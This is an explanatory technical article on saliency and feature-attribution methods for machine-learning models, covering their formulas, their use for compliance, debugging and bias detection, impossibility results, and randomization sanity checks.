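# Using saliency explanations for regulatory compliance, debugging and bias detection: what each task demands of an explanation method

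## What saliency explanations are and why people want them

A saliency explanation is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a machine-learning model's input mattered to the model's output. The parts can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, and each part's score is its attribution. For images, people usually draw the attributions over the input as a heat map, which they call a saliency map. Researchers also call this kind of explanation feature attribution or feature importance.

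The Radiological Society of North America once ran a challenge in which teams used several thousand hand X-rays to build models that predict a child's age in months. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained a neural network on these images and drew saliency maps for it. If a hospital adopted a model of this kind and attached a map to every estimate, a regulator, an engineer and a bias auditor might all use the same coloured picture for different purposes. The regulator would want a reason for one child's result that the hospital could tell the family and defend. The engineer, having noticed that some estimates are a year too high, would want to see whether the model relies on the bones or on something else in the picture, such as the metal letter that marks left and right. The auditor would ask whether the errors are larger for girls, or for children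 of some ethnic groups, and what in the images leads to that.

A model is a function that turns an input into one or more scores. Its parameters are the numbers inside that function, often millions of them. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, compares its outputs with the right answers people have supplied (the training labels, here the children's ages), and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Adebayo and colleagues write an input as a list of $d$ numbers, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and a model that sorts inputs into $C$ classes as a function $S: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$. In their notation, an explanation map is a function $E: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^d$ that returns one attribution for every number in the input.

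The notation $E(x)$ includes only the input. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) uses $g(f, x)$ for the same object, which also includes the model $f$. This notation is more accurate because an explanation of a model should depend on the model, although Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations from some popular methods hardly do.

### How the methods compute their scores

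A model alone does not determine how to calculate the importance of each input feature. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one prediction must be divided among $d$ unknown attributions, so infinitely many answers fit. Each method uses its own rule to choose one.

The simplest rule is the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

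where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. It measures how fast the score would change if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by starting from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, in which the size of each weight in $w$ gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images they kept the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The whole map costs one backward pass through the network. Their own use for it was locating objects: in a 2013 localisation contest the maps gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had more than image labels to learn from.

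Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature it belongs to:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, so a pixel with value zero always gets an attribution of zero.

Both rules fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network as an example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, and the gradient gives the only feature there is an attribution of 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, a reference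 input such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$E(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. This matters when the score itself is used as a number, as in setting an insurance premium.

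The three rules can disagree widely even on a model as simple as a linear credit score. Suppose the score is 3 × (years in current job) − 2 × (missed payments), and an applicant has one year in the job and four missed payments.

| Method | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 1 year and 1 missed payment | 0 | −6 |

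The gradient ranks time in the job as the more important feature, while gradient times input ranks missed payments higher. Integrated gradients gives time in the job no importance when the baseline is an applicant who has also been in the job for a year. All three rows of the table are correct. The gradient measures how the score responds to a one-unit change in a feature, while integrated gradients divides the difference in score between this applicant and the baseline applicant among the features. A reader who doesn't know what each row measures will draw the wrong conclusion.

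SmoothGrad is an averaging step that an analyst can put on top of any of these methods to reduce the speckle in their maps:

$$E_{sg}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

It computes the map for $N$ copies of the input, each with a little random noise $g_i$ added, and takes the mean.

Guided Backpropagation changes the way the gradient travels back through the network. At each ReLU it applies the rule

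$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above and $f^l$ is the activation that the layer had when the network processed the input. An ordinary gradient applies only the condition on $f^l$. The extra condition throws away every negative signal on the way down, which makes for clean and sharp pictures. It also means, as Wang and colleagues note, that the method cannot identify parts of the input that counted against the output.

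Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each one recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The method first weights each grid by its average gradient and then adds the grids up, keeping the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

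Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a blurry patch over a region of the image. For finer detail, some people multiply it by the Guided Backpropagation map, which gives Guided Grad-CAM.

All six need the gradients of a network. LIME and SHAP, the other two common methods, only need to run the model and read its output, so they work on any kind of model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a single prediction by testing altered versions of the input. For a sentence, it deletes words at random to make many versions, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which words remain, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the attributions. For a table, LIME varies the columns, and for an image it blanks out patches. Someone has to decide how far the versions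 may stray from the original, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, that nobody has made clear what that setting is supposed to control.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. Exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues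 calculate that a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 in total.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can give different attributions for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each feature. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

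These methods are commonly used on tables and text. Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm that computes Shapley values for credit models built on tables of applicant data, and the use of integrated gradients to find the word that contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Many tests of saliency explanations involve changing something, making a second map and measuring how closely it resembles the first. Most of these comparisons use one of two measures.

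Rank correlation (Spearman's version) compares the order in which two maps place the features. If $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Two maps of four features that agree except for swapping first and second place have $\sum r_i^2 = 2$ and a rank correlation of 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact reverse. Dropping the signs before ranking can change the result greatly. If one map has attributions (4, −3, 2, −1) and another has every sign flipped, their rank correlation is 1 on absolute values and −1 on signed values. The first figure may be enough for someone who wants to know which features mattered, but the second map is exactly wrong for anyone who needs to know whether a feature helped or hurt. Adebayo and colleagues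 therefore report both correlations.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how alike two images look. It slides a small window over both and compares the brightness, the contrast and the pattern inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p, q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)}.$$

The $\mu$ are the mean values in the two windows, the $\sigma^2$ are their variances, $\sigma_{pq}$ is their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The index for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

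Adebayo and colleagues compared real saliency maps for 50 photographs with masks of random noise to find out what a low score looks like. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, both kinds of rank correlation and SSIM were below 0.001 in absolute value. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore well above chance, although it may only reflect outlines of the photograph that appear in both maps.

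### Where the three uses come from

In the opening lines of their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that explanations "could potentially" help satisfy regulatory requirements and help practitioners debug, and "perhaps" reveal bias. They presented these uses as hopes, and the works they cited for them are not about saliency maps.

People who want saliency explanations for regulatory compliance cite Goodman and Flaxman (2016), *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, would effectively give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them, because it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They said an adequate explanation must at least relate input features to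 predictions, so that one can answer questions such as which features play the largest role, and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. Attributions are an obvious candidate for answering the first question. The second compares groups of applicants, so a saliency map of one applicant's case cannot settle it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) also disputed the legal premise in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, arguing that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation.

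The main reference for debugging is a 2016 workshop paper by Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, *Debugging Machine Learning Models*. They define a bug as a damaging or baffling error on a test case and look for its cause in the training data. Their method searches for the smallest change to the training labels that would correct the error after retraining, by minimising the error that remains on the test case plus a penalty for the size of the change. They tried it on models of flight delays trained on 500,000 flights, with lists of 10 to 100 suspect flights, short enough for a person to read through. In the hospital example, such a method would return a list of radiographs whose recorded ages may be wrong, while a saliency map would return pixels. Both could help the engineer, but the success of the label-correction method is not evidence that saliency maps work for debugging.

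*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) argues that decision makers can detect potential biases in a model only if they clearly understand how it behaves. It offers a small set of if-then rules that imitates the entire model. In the main user study, 33 people each answered five questions about a network that diagnoses depression, such as whether they could be sure that the model would label a 65-year-old woman healthy. They got 94.5% right with the new rules, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% with two older kinds of rules. This is good evidence that the rules help people predict the model, but nobody in the study had to find a bias or used a saliency map.

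### Who uses explanations in practice

In 2019, Bhatt and colleagues reported the first substantial evidence on how people use explanations, from interviews with about fifty people in some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations but hoped to use them to debug models, detect data drift, give customers reasons, and supply material for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had actually done, which was narrower. Feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main readers were engineers checking a model before release. Of eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

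The interviewees had several reasons for using explanations only within their organizations. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, some took too long to compute, and others risked leaking private data. Explanations were also hard to use at scale. A company that detected smiles in video of drivers found heat maps useful for working out why its model failed on individual clips, but it had 100 million frames, and averaging the maps produced nothing anyone could interpret.

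More recent studies are smaller. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists who work with text models. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient methods such as integrated gradients. Eleven considered the methods insufficient for their purposes. Most wanted to justify outputs and win users' trust. The paper lists debugging as a motive for four people, regulatory compliance for one and finding bias for none.

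Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explanation methods and published the results in July 2026. Twenty-four had used feature attribution. When asked about their goals, 18 named debugging and model improvement, and three named regulatory compliance. The published list of goals does not include bias, so the survey does not show how common that use is. Twenty-four of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry, so the compliance figure is a poor guide to what banks or hospitals do. Fifteen of the 34 reported that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not evaluated whether theirs were correct, even though academics ought to be better placed than most to do so.

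## First step: work out what the task depends on

Before drawing any saliency maps, someone choosing or checking an explanation method can ask what would change the right answer to the task. If an engineer suspects that a model's parameters are damaged, the right answer depends on those parameters. A method whose maps stay the same whatever the parameters are cannot help, however convincing the maps look. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. If an invariance conflicts with what the task requires, the analyst can safely reject the method for that task.

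### Why an unchanging map cannot support a verdict

Suppose the hospital has two copies of its bone-age model. One is sound. The other lost its learned parameters in a file-saving error and now runs on random numbers. An analyst gets a map from one copy and has to decide which copy it is. If the method draws the same map for both, the analyst will give the same verdict for both and be wrong about one of them. More experience or a sharper picture would not help. In a similar comparison, Adebayo and colleagues could hardly tell a trained network's Guided Backpropagation map of a hand X-ray from that of a network with random parameters. This result may not carry over fully to other data, since the method passed similar tests on the specially built tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

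In practice maps vary. SmoothGrad adds random noise, LIME deletes words at random, and the analyst may be looking at any of a thousand X-rays. Let $P$ be the distribution of maps from the sound model and $Q$ the distribution from the faulty one, and suppose that the analyst is equally likely to face either model. A rule for reading maps amounts to choosing a set $A$ of maps that count as signs of a fault. The chance of a correct verdict is then

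$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - P(A)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(A) - P(A)\big).$$

The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of maps. No rule can therefore be right more often than

$$\frac{1 + d}{2}.$$

This is a standard limit in statistics, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects it to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about deciding between two hypotheses. The best possible accuracy is 50% if $d = 0$ and 55% if $d = 0.1$. To reach 95% accuracy, an analyst needs $d$ to be at least 0.9.

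For example, $d = 0.1$ if the analyst checks only whether the map highlights the metal letter on the X-ray, and this happens for 30% of X-rays with the sound model and 40% with the faulty one. The best rule is to report a fault whenever the map highlights the letter. This rule is right 40% of the time for the faulty model and 70% of the time for the sound one, which averages 55%. With maps of 100 separate X-rays, the analyst could report a fault if 35 or more highlight the letter, and would be right about 85% of the time. Using more maps doesn't improve accuracy when $d$ is 0.

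The distance $d$ has to be measured on whatever the reader uses. If two maps differ only in the fifth decimal place, a program could detect the difference every time, but a doctor comparing them as coloured pictures would not see it. Rounding a map, colouring it or cutting it down to the top three features can lower $d$ but never raise it. The 50% figure also depends on the two models being equally likely. If only one model in ten is faulty, an analyst who always answers "sound" is right 90% of the time without finding any faults.

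All of this concerns verdicts based on the map alone. An analyst who also sees the predictions would not need the map to spot a model that runs on random numbers, because its estimates of the children's ages would be obviously bad. To find out what a map contributes, one would have to compare analysts who see only the predictions with analysts who see both.

### A linear model and an edge detector

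A model with two inputs is enough to show the difference between a method that depends on the parameters and one that does not. An example is $f = 2a - b$ at the input $a = 3$, $b = 4$, with a baseline of zero, before and after its weights change.

| | $f = 2a - b$ | $f = -a + 3b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (3, 4) | 2 | 9 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, −4) | (−3, 12) |
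| Edge detector | 1 | 1 |

The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between its input and the baseline. For the original model that gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $-1 \times 4 = -4$, which sum to the model's output of 2, as completeness requires. The new weights change both attributions. The simple edge detector in the last row subtracts one value from its neighbour, so its output is $4 - 3 = 1$ whatever the weights are.

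Adebayo and colleagues work out the general linear case, but their formula has an extra factor of one half because they integrate $w\alpha$ instead of $w$ along the path from the baseline to the input. In this example, their formula would give (3, −2). Those attributions sum to 1 instead of 2, which breaks the method's summing rule. The error doesn't affect their argument, because it halves every attribution and the map still changes with the weights.

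Integrated gradients has an invariance of its own. If $a$ were 0, its attribution would be 0 whatever the weights. So with a black baseline, the black areas of an X-ray get no attribution for any model, even one that relies on a corner of the image being dark.

An edge detector is an image filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness, and it needs no training data or model. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output for three photographs with saliency maps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and the pictures looked strikingly alike. The maps closest to the edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also responded least when the model changed. When the researchers erased everything in an image except its edges, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

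They use a very small network to explain where the edges come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results to give an output $l(x)$. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ where the ReLU passes the signal on and $a_{ij} = 0$ where it blocks it. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial\, l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

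For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In an area of even brightness they are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. Near an edge only some are on, so the gradient changes. Even a filter of random numbers therefore produces a map with visible edges. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that stacked layers may behave similarly, but their derivation covers only a single layer.

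Edges are especially misleading as false evidence because they fall on the features people expect a good model to use. On a hand X-ray, an edge detector traces the bones. A radiologist shown that outline as an explanation might well conclude that the model had learned to use the bones.

### What six tasks depend on

For any task, the analyst can imagine changing each factor that might matter while the rest stay fixed, and ask whether the right answer would change. The table does this for six common tasks. In it, "labels" are the right answers recorded in the data, the "decision threshold" is the score that separates a yes from a no, and the "population" is the range of cases used for comparison.

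| Task | Parameters | Labels | This input | Decision threshold | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reset weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Finding mislabelled training examples | Only as a route to the labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finding outliers | Only as a route to the data | If the label is the odd part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding shortcuts | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
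| Finding bias between groups | Yes | If bias means unequal error rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stating reasons for a refusal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If the baseline is a group of applicants |

To help find mislabelled examples, a saliency method must also depend on the model's parameters. Whether a label is wrong does not itself depend on them, since a child's wrongly recorded age stays wrong when somebody resets the model. But a saliency map can carry information about the labels only through the parameters that training derived from them.

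The threshold column matters because nearly all of these methods explain the score, and the score stays the same when the threshold moves. Suppose the output of 2 in the linear example is an applicant's credit score. A lender that requires 1 accepts this applicant and a lender that requires 3 refuses, but the attributions are (6, −4) in both cases. They might help explain the refusal only if someone connects them to the threshold, for instance by choosing a baseline applicant who just passes.

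Changing the threshold can also make bias appear or disappear. Suppose three applicants from one group score 2, 4 and 6, and three from another score 1, 3 and 5. With a threshold of 2.5, two applicants pass in each group. Raising the threshold to 3.5 leaves two passing in the first group but only one in the second, although every attribution stays the same. A single applicant's map also contains no information about the other five applicants, so comparing the groups requires data on both.

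The abstract of Adebayo and colleagues' paper lists three tasks for which insensitive methods are inadequate: debugging a model, finding outliers in its data, and explaining how it has learned to connect inputs with outputs. It leaves out regulatory compliance, although the introduction mentions this among the hoped-for uses of explanations. The omission is reasonable, because whether compliance depends on the model's parameters varies with what the law requires. A duty to say why one applicant was refused clearly depends on them, but a duty to disclose which kinds of data a system uses might need only a list of the table's columns, which stays the same after retraining.

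### Tasks that do not need the model

An invariance does no harm when the right answer has the same invariance. If the task is to outline the objects in a photograph, for example, retraining a classifier does not change the correct outlines. Saliency methods can be good at such tasks, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some of them are a form of image processing, like edge detection, segmentation or noise removal. They mention a system that uses Guided Backpropagation to help find shadows in ultrasound scans. If such a system marks the shadows correctly, it matters little that Guided Backpropagation is unsuitable for explaining a diagnosis.

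A map that does not depend on the learned parameters may still depend on the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers before training. Architecture alone can do a lot. For example, researchers have removed noise from images and filled in missing areas by fitting a randomly initialised network to only the damaged image. An engineer studying what a convolutional design contributes by itself could learn something from an untrained network's maps. Adebayo and colleagues would restrict methods that produce such maps to tasks like this, where knowing the architecture is enough.

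### Why dependence on the model is not enough

A method can be sensitive to every parameter and still explain nothing. For example, a program could colour the pixels using a checksum of the parameters, a short number that changes whenever any of them changes. Its maps would differ between almost any two models, but they would not show which pixels mattered. Sensitivity only means that an explanation might contain the information a task needs.

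Maps from useful methods also change when nothing is wrong. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify heart traces and differed only in the random seed used for training. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. An analyst who treated every changed map as a sign of a fault would raise many false alarms. In the bound, $P$ has to include the whole range of maps that fault-free models produce, which can make $d$ much smaller than it appears from comparing two individual models.

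Correlated features make this kind of disagreement unavoidable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and another equally accurate model mostly on the second. A faithful ranking of the features must then differ between the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves from this that no ranking of correlated features can rank every pair while being both faithful to the model and stable across equally good models. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer.

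An attribution can also describe the model correctly but mislead someone who is asking about the world. Imagine that the brightness of a bone on an X-ray is the sum of its density, which rises with age, and the machine's exposure setting, which is unrelated to age. The brightness of the empty background depends only on the exposure. The best model for predicting age subtracts the background from the bone, so the background gets a negative attribution even though it contains no information about age. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give importance to suppressors. An engineer who mistook the highlighted background for a shortcut and cropped it out would make the model worse.

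### What the impossibility theorem shows

The most general result of this kind is a theorem about methods that do depend on the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the summing rule that integrated gradients and SHAP both follow. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.

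The theorem also needs a moderately rich class of possible models, which roughly means that a model's behaviour close to the input must not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The question has to be about behaviour close to the input, and the baseline has to lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Under these conditions, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model would respond to a small change in the input. More exactly, for any rule that turns attributions into a yes or a no, the rate of correct yeses and the rate of correct noes sum to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the sum a coin toss achieves.

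Two single-feature models show how this happens. The input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and we want to know whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise the score.

| | $-0.5x$ | $0.5x^4 - x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Score at $x = 1$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient at $x = 1$ | −0.5 | 1 |
| Score at $x = 1.1$ | −0.55 | −0.37 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which is −0.5 for both models. But increasing $x$ lowers the first model's score and raises the second's, so somebody who sees only the attribution has to guess which way the score will move. This is the invariance argument again, with $d = 0$. The attribution depends on the parameters only through the scores at the two ends of the path, so changing the scores in between has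 no effect on it.

The problem remains when a model has more features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that a complete method that gives zero to features the model does not use must treat any function of one feature in exactly this way. If the method is also linear, the result extends to sums of such functions, so the same ambiguity can arise for each feature of a credit score that adds up one term per feature.

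The theorem covers describing local behaviour, finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. It does not imply that SHAP is always wrong. The guarantee fails because some pairs of models have identical attributions and opposite behaviour, and an analyst with good reason to believe that the model is close to linear can rule out many of those pairs. The gradient, which is not complete, gives the correct answer to the question in the table. So does running the model once more at $x = 1.1$. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, which means defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly.

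### Replies from 2025 and 2026

How much curvature does it take for attributions to go wrong? Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a bound. For a smooth model, a method that is complete, linear and gives zero to unused features produces the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds to small changes in the model in a limited way, the size of the remainder is at most

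$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ measures how strongly the method responds to changes in the model. A linear model has $M = 0$ and no remainder. For $0.5x^4 - x$, the gradient part at $x = 1$ is 1 and the remainder is −1.5, which is enough to reverse the sign. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They keep linearity, drop completeness and build attributions up from very simple functions. That takes their method outside the theorem's conditions, but it does not prove that the new attributions answer any particular question better.

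Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the models $g$ in some class $\mathcal{F}$ that agree with the real model $f$ at the input $x_0$, and then keep those that would also get the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

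If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. Every method that does not depend on the model produces trivial explanations. An explanation is informative if it also narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

Even the gradient often fails by this standard. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. But if the model may also contain tiny wiggles, its gradient at one point can take any value while its predictions elsewhere hardly change, so the explanation is uninformative. SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth is limited, but not otherwise. These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply facts about the model's simplicity or stability.

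Günther and colleagues apply a strict standard that counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty, and their results cover only tabular data. An engineer can often work with a clue that is usually right. The researchers acknowledge this, saying that uninformative explanations may be harmless in debugging, where the engineer can test any suspicion they raise. They see a bigger problem in legal settings, where the recipient of an explanation expects to rely on it.

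*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks the internal components of a language model by training the ranking directly on a goal the user chooses. Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to it. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores need not sum to anything, and the method optimises the task itself, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. But it scores parts of the network, so it does not by itself tell a loan applicant which facts in the application mattered.

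Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, obtained a guarantee for SHAP by narrowing the question to whether a model uses a given feature at all. Analysts commonly average a feature's absolute SHAP values over their data and discard the feature if the average is small. This can be a mistake even when the average is zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every data point. SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs on those combinations can cancel out the feature's effect on real data.

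To fix this, the analyst first shuffles each column of the table separately, which breaks the links between features, then runs SHAP on the shuffled rows and averages the absolute values as before. A small average then guarantees that the feature has little effect on the model's output over the shuffled rows, even with KernelSHAP, the approximation that most people run. Some of those rows are implausible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so a feature can fail the test because of its effect on applicants who could not exist.

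## How to test whether a method depends on the model and the data

It is often hard to tell from a method's formula what its maps depend on, so Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The model parameter randomization test compares a method's maps before and after random numbers replace the model's learned parameters. The data randomization test compares maps from a model trained on the true labels with maps from a model trained on shuffled labels. Neither test requires knowing the correct map, which is useful because the correct map is unknown for most models.

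### Replacing the parameters with random numbers

This test needs the trained model, some inputs and the explanation method, with the settings that people will use in practice.

1. Draw a map for each input and record which class it explains. Keep to that class throughout, even if the randomized model predicts another one.
2. Reset the output layer by drawing new parameters from the distribution that the network started from before training. Include the biases and any normalization variables.
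3. Check that the model's scores have changed.
4. Draw the maps again and measure how similar they are to the originals, using rank correlation with and without signs and, for images, SSIM.
5. Reset the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the whole network is random.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new random numbers and average the results.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. It shows how a map changes as the network loses everything it learned. They also ran an independent version, in which the analyst restores each layer before resetting the next, to check whether the map depends on a particular layer. The free library Quantus can run both, as well as a cascade that starts from the input side. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* used all three, and correlations were already low after the first layer was reset.

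A few hundred inputs are enough for this test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) used 200 photographs and reported confidence intervals to justify the number. If the similarity score varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.06, 100 images give an average accurate to within about 0.01.

There is no agreed pass mark, so the analyst has to compare the scores with those of unrelated maps, which are usually close to zero for rank correlation and SSIM. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives an example of a clear pass. Its maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomized every parameter of the model and drew new maps for 100 photographs. The correlation between old and new maps was 0.278. The area that both maps highlighted was only 4.2% of the area that at least one of them highlighted.

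### Shuffling the training labels

1. Shuffle the labels in the training set, so that a picture of a 3 may now carry the label 7.
2. Train a new network of the same design on these labels until its training accuracy is above 95%.
3. Check that its accuracy on unseen examples is at chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.
4. Draw maps for the same test inputs and classes with both networks, and compare them as before.

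The 95% figure comes from Adebayo and colleagues. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, so a network can reach this accuracy only by memorizing its training examples. If training stopped much earlier, the parameters might still be close to their random starting values, and the experiment would largely repeat the parameter test. Chance-level accuracy on unseen examples confirms that the network has learned nothing general about the labels.

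A method that ignores all the parameters must fail both tests. A method that depends on them could pass the parameter test but fail the label-shuffling test if it responded only to patterns that any training produces. The label-shuffling test requires a complete training run, and many later papers report only the parameter test.

### What Adebayo and colleagues found

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and reset its parameters in 17 steps. They also ran it on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and used these networks for the shuffled-label test. They drew the new parameters from a narrow bell curve around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

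| Method | After randomizing the parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The object stays visible, but the signed ranking collapses | Depends on the measure |

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed with shuffled labels too.

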